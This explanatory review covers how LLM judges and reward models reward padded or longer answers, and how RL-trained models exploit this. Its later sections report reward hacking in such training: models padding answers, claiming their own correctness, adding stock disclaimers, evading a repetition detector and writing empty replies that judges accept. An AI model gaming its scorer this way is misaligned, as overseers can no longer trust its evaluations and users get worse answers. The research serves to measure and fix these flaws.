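Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the new items in front of the old ones. So a list of five, for example, became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

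Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be luck. The two answers in each pair have the same content, so a preference for the longer one is hard to defend. GPT-4 also wrote the padding, so any bias towards its own writing would have raised its failure rate.

All three judges are now obsolete. Later tests don't support the conclusion that better models solved the problem, though GPT-4's result could suggest it. This is partly because the later tests are harder. In the list test, a judge only has to detect repeated points. In practice, the padded answer usually differs from the other answer in other ways too, and the judge has to weigh the extra text against a real fault.

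### Padding an answer that contains an error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 pairs of this harder kind from questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. Each pair has a correct answer and a flawed copy in which GPT-4o planted one error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. GPT-4o then expanded the flawed copy to about twice its length, keeping the error, while the correct answer stayed the same.

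The table gives results for seven judges released in 2024 and 2025. The first column of figures is an average, calculated for this report, of the accuracies Li and colleagues give for four kinds of error.

| Judge | Correct before padding | Correct before and after | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about 86% | 51.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | about 92% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 92% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
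| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 95% | 82.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 96% | 85.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 96% | 85.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 95% | 92.9% | 5.9% |

Most of the verdicts that change after padding go from correct to wrong. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in about 92 of 100 pairs before padding, but padding turned roughly 30 of those verdicts wrong, leaving only 62 correct both before and after. Llama-3.3-70B had the same accuracy before padding, and nearly as many of its correct verdicts became wrong. A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on padded ones.

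Judges also change their verdicts for other reasons, so the effect of padding has to be compared with a baseline. When GPT-4o rewrote both answers in a more polished style, the seven judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. Sonnet 4.5 changed 4.9% after polishing and 5.9% after padding, so padding alone can explain little of the change. GPT-4o changed 33.3% after padding, compared with 4.5% after polishing.

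The weak point of this test is that the model may have added some true and useful detail when it expanded an explanation to twice its length. Li and colleagues checked the padding's length automatically but not its content. They also asked judges for the answer that was "more accurate, complete, and reliable", so a judge could credit the longer answer with being more complete. The longer answer still contained the planted error, though, and in a medical or legal answer an error usually matters more than extra explanation.

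They also lengthened the worse answers in the existing benchmark JudgeBench by about half, with instructions to restate existing points and add no facts. This would have been a cleaner test of padding, but the results are not in their published tables.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) adds repeated sentences to the end of a good reference answer and has the judge choose between the padded and original versions, in both orders. The only judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a laptop. It picked the padded answer in 7.5% of judgements in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi.

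These percentages come from 40 judgements per language, so English had 3 failures and Hindi had 10. Those judgements cover only ten reference answers, each at two levels of padding and in two orders. According to the formula KC prints, both levels add a single sentence. The results suggest that a small judge usually rejects exact repetition, but they can't establish that it does worse in Hindi.

BabelJudge also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, which has a blind spot for padding. If v is the share of padded answers that the judge prefers, the score is multiplied by

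1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1).

This factor stays at 1 until v exceeds one half, so a judge could prefer the padded copy 45% of the time without penalty. Hindi has the highest reliability score of the four languages even though it has the most failures on padding.

### Longer answers are often better

Much of the evidence for length bias is that judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may be better. An answer that covers four causes of a war is usually longer than one that covers two, and a fair judge should often prefer it.

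Suppose the longer answer is better in a share p of pairs. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better and b its accuracy when the shorter one is. The judge picks the longer answer in a share

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

of all pairs. If p is 0.6 and the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, it picks the longer answer in 56% of pairs. It has no length bias, because its accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is longer. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, it picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs. Its overall accuracy is 78%, almost the same as before, but it now gets far more wrong when the shorter answer is better.

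The difference a − b is therefore a better measure than the raw share, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines length bias this way. It can still mislead if pairs in which the shorter answer wins are harder to judge. A short correct answer often wins because the long one contains a subtle error, which a judge with no length bias could also miss.

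*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The benchmark includes human preferences on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. People favoured the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and the twelve judges favoured it in 64.9% on average. Most of the judges' apparent preference for length therefore matches a human preference, and the excess is 4.7 percentage points.

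| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, compared with humans |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 points |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 |

The two negative figures don't show that small models dislike long answers. A judge that chose at random would favour the longer answer half the time, about 10 points less often than the human annotators did. More generally, if ties are left aside and a judge has the same accuracy a whichever answer is longer, its expected difference from humans is

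−(1 − a) × (2p − 1).

With p at 0.602 and an accuracy of 80%, that is about −4 points. Random errors push the share of choices that go to the longer answer towards 50%, and so does a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Qwen2.5-7B picked the first answer in both orders in 45.7% of its decisions, and each of those decisions counts as half a vote for the longer answer. Its slightly negative figure may therefore hide some preference for length. The same reasoning suggests that the other judges' positive figures are, if anything, too low.

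Two further results make a real length bias more likely. On overall quality, the judges matched people almost exactly when the two answers differed in length by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than people did. In cases where the human annotator saw a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

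Safety is a useful check because it gives little reason to prefer a longer answer. People rated 94.6% of the pairs as equally safe. All twelve LLM judges still favoured the longer answer on safety more often than people did, by 6.2 points on average.

Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in these answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of extra words. The human labels are also uncertain because only one annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it. If people are also biased toward longer answers, the difference between judges and people understates the judges' bias.

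### Detail that is informative but wrong

Zou and colleagues tried to separate length from information. They studied models that judge answers to questions about images, and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative. GPT-4o could not see the image and was told to ignore correctness. In one example, someone asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly explains that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it is on the bench. The judge model picked the answer with the invented name, although it gave the correct answer when asked the question directly.

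Zou and colleagues measured a judge's bias toward more informative answers as its accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when people preferred the less informative one. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, the gap was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers made the answers equal in length, the gaps fell to 44.6 and 33.7 points, so length seems to account for less than half of the bias.

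Part of the remaining gap may come from difficulty, because a judge usually has to spot a false detail in the more informative answer to correctly prefer the other one. But the judges hardly used the image. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, so GPT-4o was mostly comparing the two texts.

An invented park name adds a new, false claim, so it isn't strictly padding, but the result still matters for padding. If judges reward text that looks informative, an elaborate restatement of an answer should gain more than an empty phrase of the same length, such as "The document discusses", which offers no detail.

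### Grades that hardly move

The strongest contrary evidence comes from educational testing. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that grades short written answers about difficult situations at work or school, such as a quarrel between two project leaders. A language model checks each answer for signs of the relevant skill, such as ways of managing a disagreement, and a simple regression turns the results into a grade from 1 to 5, which is not supposed to depend on spelling or style.

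Researchers added four kinds of text to 545 student answers and graded the answers again. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change in grade, measured in standard deviations.

| Added text | Average words | Average grade | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | – |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
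| A rewording of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising to be respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The reworded scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average grade, so length alone had no visible effect. Duplication lowered the average by 0.29 points. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, duplication raised grades by 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, with a scorer built on an older kind of language model.

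The only addition that helped was the stock sentence, a promise to approach the situation in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner". Walsh and Ivan count it as meaningful text, which is debatable. The sentence describes relevant behaviour, but a student can memorise it and attach it to almost any answer, so in a test of personal skills it serves much the same purpose as a truism in a biography.

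These results are averages, so large gains for some students could cancel out losses for others. The experiment also tested only one system, made by the company Walsh and Ivan work for. But not all of the results make the system look good, and they fit Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that a prompted GPT-4 model gave lower scores to summaries with empty suffixes.

The system may resist padding because its regression works on signs of a particular skill, and a second copy of an answer contains no new ones. A judge given a general instruction to pick the better answer can more easily count length as thoroughness. Walsh and Ivan didn't test a simpler version of their grader, so they can't say how much of the resistance comes from this design and how much from the newer models.

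### Translation scorers that mark long texts down

Some scorers have the opposite bias. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality estimation, in which a program scores a translation without a human reference. They scored passages of one to five consecutive segments from the same document, using professional translations from English into ten languages. They treated these translations as free of errors, so adding segments should not have changed the quality.

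All six scorers rated the five-segment passages lower in every language. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, a trained metric, and 5.4 to 13.5 for a judge based on Qwen3-8B. The judges in this test list the errors they find and add up penalties of 4 points for each minor error and 20 for each major one. A longer passage offers more chances for a false alarm, and one every few segments is enough to lower the score. Averaging over segments would avoid this problem but would again let padding hide a bad sentence.

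Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's length penalty to its training data, where long translations without errors are rare. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce the length preference. When the researchers trained the model to predict errors per unit of length instead, the penalty shrank for passages of more than three segments, which supports their explanation.

Each segment added to a longer passage translates more of the source, however, so the extra length isn't padding. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment to test something closer to padding. They had a language model rephrase translations, chose a shorter and a longer version of each, and kept 1,759 pairs that two bilingual annotators had independently rated as equal in quality. A scorer with no length bias would favour the shorter version half the time.

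| Scorer | Shorter version favoured, from English | Shorter version favoured, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained metrics tended to favour the shorter version, two of the LLM judges were close to neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version in almost 60% of pairs. Qwen3-8B penalised long passages more than any other scorer did, but had almost no preference between a short and a long wording of the same passage. "Biased against length" can therefore mean either a penalty for more content or a preference for concise wording, and only the preference bears directly on padding.

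### Near-empty answers that pass as correct

An LLM judge can also accept an answer that contains almost no text. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that check answers to reasoning problems. The judge receives a question, the correct answer and a response, and replies yes or no. The task looks easy because the judge only has to compare the response with the correct answer.

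"One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge" tested whether LLM judges would accept responses that contain no answer. It replaced the responses with ten fixed strings. Some were single symbols, such as a colon or a full stop, and others were the openings of a solution, such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." Across five sets of problems, judges marked up to 80% of these responses as correct. General models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 made this mistake, and so did models trained specifically to check answers.

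Larger models weren't consistently harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model sometimes solves the problem itself, then accepts the response without checking it because its own solution matches the correct answer.

To fix this, they retrained the judge. They cut 20,000 solutions off after the first sentence, labelled the fragments as incorrect, and added them to about 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the empty responses and still performed well on ordinary ones. The fragments closely resemble the solution openings in the test, so the model's success on those openings is unsurprising. But it also rejected the bare symbols, which look quite different, so it had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

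Similar training might help AlignScore or MiniCheck reject "The document discusses". But the empty text replaces the answer instead of padding it, as in He and colleagues' test of UniEval and the constant answers that can win chatbot benchmarks.

### Why the results differ

Length affects some judges much more than others, and the differences between judges seem fairly stable across tests. Li and colleagues' experiment and Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison with humans both included GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both, length affected GPT-4o-mini the most and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Three models are too few to prove much, but the tests agreed despite using different answers and different measures. Newer models mostly do better, but larger models don't reliably do so. Qwen3-32B had a much smaller excess preference for length than the older and larger Qwen2.5-72B.

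A judge's bias tends to look larger when it chooses between two answers than when it grades each one separately, even if the underlying preference is the same. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, the stock sentence raised the average grade by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which hardly matters to one student. In a choice between two answers of otherwise equal quality, the same advantage could decide every close comparison. Separate grading doesn't remove the preference, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each translation separately and still gave the longer ones higher scores. None of these studies gave the same judge the same padded answers in both formats, so they don't settle how much the format matters.

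A reference answer sometimes helps. MetricX-24 penalised long passages less when it had a human translation to compare them with, possibly because the translation indicated how long a good one should be. But the judges that accepted a lone colon as an answer also had the correct answer, so a reference helps only if the judge compares the response with it.

Exact repetition seems to be the least effective padding. It lowered grades in Walsh and Ivan's test and usually failed against even a small judge in KC's test. Fluent elaboration worked much better on several stronger models. One likely reason is that a repeated sentence is easy to recognise, while a reworded explanation resembles the extra detail in a good answer. The reworded lists of 2023 fall in between, since they worked on the weaker judges almost every time but on GPT-4 only twice.

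The judge's instructions may also encourage a preference for length. According to Zou and colleagues, common judging prompts include "depth" and "level of detail" as criteria alongside accuracy. Under such a prompt, a judge should prefer a longer answer when it adds true, relevant detail, but not when it repeats itself. To tell these apart, the judge has to identify what each sentence adds, which is much harder than detecting that one answer is longer.

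## What happens when a model is trained against a scorer that rewards padding?

A model trained against a scorer that rewards padding often learns to pad, even if nobody has told it about the weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained on medical questions and rewarded for meeting lists of criteria. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Three strong judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

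### How training finds the weakness

Ramprasad and Wallace had to search for phrases that might raise scores and then test them. Reinforcement learning does this kind of search automatically. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the scorer gives each one a reward. An update then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In one common version of the method, the strength of the push on each answer is

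advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Take an invented example in which the prompt asks when the PlayStation 4 went on sale in the UK. The scorer averages over sentences. It gives 0.7 to a sentence with the right date, 0.3 to one with a wrong date, and 0.9 to the filler "This answer is consistent with the available information". The model happens to write these four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
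|---|---|---|
| Right date | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Right date and filler | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Wrong date | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Wrong date and filler | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The update favours the right date, but it also favours the filler. If the model eventually learns the date and always gives it, its answers differ only in whether they contain filler. When half of them do, the padded answers get an advantage of +0.05 and the plain ones −0.05. If the model never gets the date right, the advantages are +0.15 and −0.15, so the push towards filler is strongest on questions the model can't answer. The same filler also raises the score on every prompt, whereas learning one date helps with only one question.

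Training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes, but even rare patterns appear with enough samples. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each prompt. If one answer in a hundred ended with an empty sentence, about 15% of prompts, or nearly 1,900 of their 12,519 medical training prompts, would have at least one such answer in a single pass.

Rennie and colleagues' captioning models learned to use "with a" in this way, and newer models have learned to include claims that their answers are good. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers began to include claims during training that they were correct or met the criteria, and the judge could give these answers high scores. At one checkpoint, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers in the group got full marks. Some of those prompts may have been easy, but when every answer in a group gets the same score, the scores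 can't push the model towards better answers.

The change can be sudden. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training run on reasoning problems. For some time, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, but this did no damage. At step 361, the model began producing long, highly repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct, and the run collapsed within five updates. The setup included a repetition detector, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

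### Longer answers and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They fit its scores R₁ and R₂ so that

P(answer 1 is preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the resulting improvement came from length alone. It used three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD).

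| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
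| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in how the reward models learned. The models had almost no confidence either way on most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

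To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, where the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

The length-only reward ignored content. It was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Models trained on it won about as often as models trained on a learned reward.

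Language models judged these comparisons, and Singhal et al. acknowledge that such judges may favour long answers too. But that bias can't fully explain the results. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else as well, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive. The study didn't measure how much of the added text was padding, and some of it probably told readers something new.

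### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

A rubric was supposed to be harder to exploit than an overall quality score because it lists specific criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and in Mahmoud et al.'s data the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. They used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions.

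This reward can fail because the judge gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues regraded the answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They calculated the share of newly credited criteria, meaning those credited since the previous checkpoint 25 steps earlier, that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

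*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a repair, detects reward hacking by a similar gap between the training judge and a stronger one. That gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because both judges apply the same criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also asked their panel to compare answers without a rubric, which produced the 78.4% preference for the untrained model. This result comes from the run with the stronger training judge, so a weak judge can't be the main cause. On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained model when using the rubric and the untrained model when not using it.

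Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model higher only on completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. These results are probably due in part to the judges being instructed to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most doctors would probably agree with that instruction, but it means the scores are not the judges' unprompted opinion.

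To see what the rubrics rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Nearly all the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes something (all kinds) | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
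| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Avoids something (all kinds) | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Respects a prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance arises because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe exploiting rubrics as overfitting. Any one rubric is only a sample of the criteria someone could reasonably have written, and the model learns to satisfy that sample.

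During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. When Mahmoud et al. compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, the share of "includes something" criteria that an answer met correlated at 0.53 with its length and at 0.20 with its number of incorrect claims. The correlation with the error rate was close to zero, so the typical added claim was about as reliable as the rest. But a patient reading a longer answer will come across more mistakes. Much of the added text makes new claims, so it isn't padding in the strict sense.

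Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these links are correlational. They didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the damage shrinks, and they ran each setup only once. When they tested the same trained model on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written criteria, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. They note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on including something. But those rubrics weren't used in the training or in the rubric-free ratings, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

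*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultations. Coverage of the criteria rose by five points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened at both model sizes and in every repeat of the training. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in nearly all of them. Because the runs agreed, Mahmoud et al.'s result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

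### Disclaimers

Safety disclaimers are the clearest example of padding in Mahmoud and colleagues' results. A typical disclaimer criterion gives credit if the answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer. The share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose by 34.9 percentage points, more than for any other kind of criterion. These criteria carry only 8.4% of the weight but account for roughly a fifth of the total gain in the rubric score.

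The average safety rating from judges without the rubric fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. This may be because a general warning does little for a reader if the advice above it contains more mistakes.

Some disclaimers are useful. Someone who describes chest pain should hear that they need a doctor, and some of the untrained model's answers may have left out an important warning. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that boilerplate can satisfy these criteria, but their figures don't separate stock warnings from useful ones. A criterion that names the particular danger, such as a drug interaction, would be harder to meet with a stock sentence.

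### Training on factuality rewards

A reward for factual precision can push a model towards saying very little or towards adding easy true claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes both problems. In an early experiment at Meta, a model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

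Their solution adds two terms to precision:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W.

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments.

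| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

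The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen et al. looked at its answers and found more general statements, which were correct but less relevant to the question. Like F1@K, the detail term rewards any supported claim, however trivial. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, but it fell below 50% again when they gave detail ten times the weight.

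Precision alone did not make the answers shorter here. This may be because the formula adds 1 to the denominator, so a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while fifty correct claims score 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term therefore favours longer answers at the same precision, even when λ is 0.

The detail term seems too small to have had such a large effect. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The conclusions also depend entirely on automatic judges, because Chen and colleagues considered human checking too expensive.

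Other teams have also needed extra reward terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference reward, a format reward and a length penalty to its factuality reward. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training raised accuracy but led models to make fewer claims. One model learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions on the FActScore benchmark, which is better than inventing answers but gives the reader no information.

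Amatya et al. saw both kinds of drift when they retrained one base model with five published methods. FAITH, which trains the model to give short answers to quiz questions, cut biographies to an average of 0.6 claims and had the highest precision, 37%. KnowRL increased the number of claims from 27.6 to 29.8, but precision fell from 35% to 28%.

They also reran Meta's method with a tenth of the published training. The reward was higher for biographies with more true but irrelevant claims, so the model had an incentive to add them. But its biographies contained such claims less often than those from any other method that produced long answers. Longer training might have led the model to exploit the incentive, but this run doesn't show that happening.

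### When the pressure stays harmless

Mild optimisation can improve a model even when the scorer is flawed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the whole gain, but the training reward continued to rise after that point and so did not reveal the decline.

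Mahmoud et al. propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows while the model is learning what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how different the two models' answers have become. (This λ is separate from the detail weight in Meta's reward.) If padding adds g to the reward and changes nothing else, and training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, then

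new odds of padding = old odds × exp(g/λ).

If 1% of the starting model's answers contain padding and g is 0.1, the share in the trained model would be about 2% when λ is 0.12, 11% when λ is 0.04, and more than 99% when λ is 0.01. Singhal and colleagues used 0.12 and 0.04, and Mahmoud and colleagues used 0.01, but their rewards have different scales, so these percentages only illustrate how sharply the result depends on λ.

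In Singhal et al.'s experiments, tripling the penalty for departing from the starting model, from 0.04 to 0.12, cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. On RLCD the average barely changed, going from 94 tokens to 97. The more heavily penalised models also lost slightly more often than they won against the standard ones. But some penalty helped. When Singhal et al. removed it from the length-only training, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, although the answers became longer. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text, which the starting model would rarely write.

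Padding also earns no extra reward when a program can check the answer exactly. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, a solution that reaches 42 gets the same reward with or without an empty sentence. But an exact check doesn't penalise padding either, and the repetitive solutions in *Stop Summation* were harmful because the checker had marked them as correct.

The protection is weaker if a language model does the checking. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed attempt to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judging the answers. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B was writing generic replies with no content instead of answering the questions.

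## Do length controls solve the problem?

Length controls solve only part of the problem. They reduce the advantage of long answers, but they count words without checking whether the words add information. An empty three-word sentence hardly changes a text's length, so the text keeps almost all of the score increase from adding it. Controls can also lower the score of a long answer that was better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate.

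### How AlpacaEval adjusts a win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A model answers each one, and an LLM judge estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than the one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

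They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(d/σ) + instruction term.

Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of d, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The instruction term accounts for tasks that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline. To get the adjusted win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the log-odds back to probabilities, and average them.

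GPT-4's version of June 2023 gained a lot from this. Its answers were on average only 56% as long as the baseline's, and its win rate was 15.8%. The adjusted rate is 30.2%. If we ignore the differences between instructions, the two rates correspond to

ln(0.158 / 0.842) = −1.67 and ln(0.302 / 0.698) = −0.84.

The length term therefore accounts for about −0.83, and removing it multiplies the model's odds of winning by 2.3. The real calculation averages over all 805 instructions, so these figures are approximate.

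### The first gains and their limits

To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues asked models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows how much this one instruction changed the win rates of four models.

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, from concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
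| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

The adjustment made the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral much steadier. Across all the models, the typical variation in scores relative to the average fell from 25% to 10%. But the score gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the older GPT-4, and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because asking for detail can produce a better answer.

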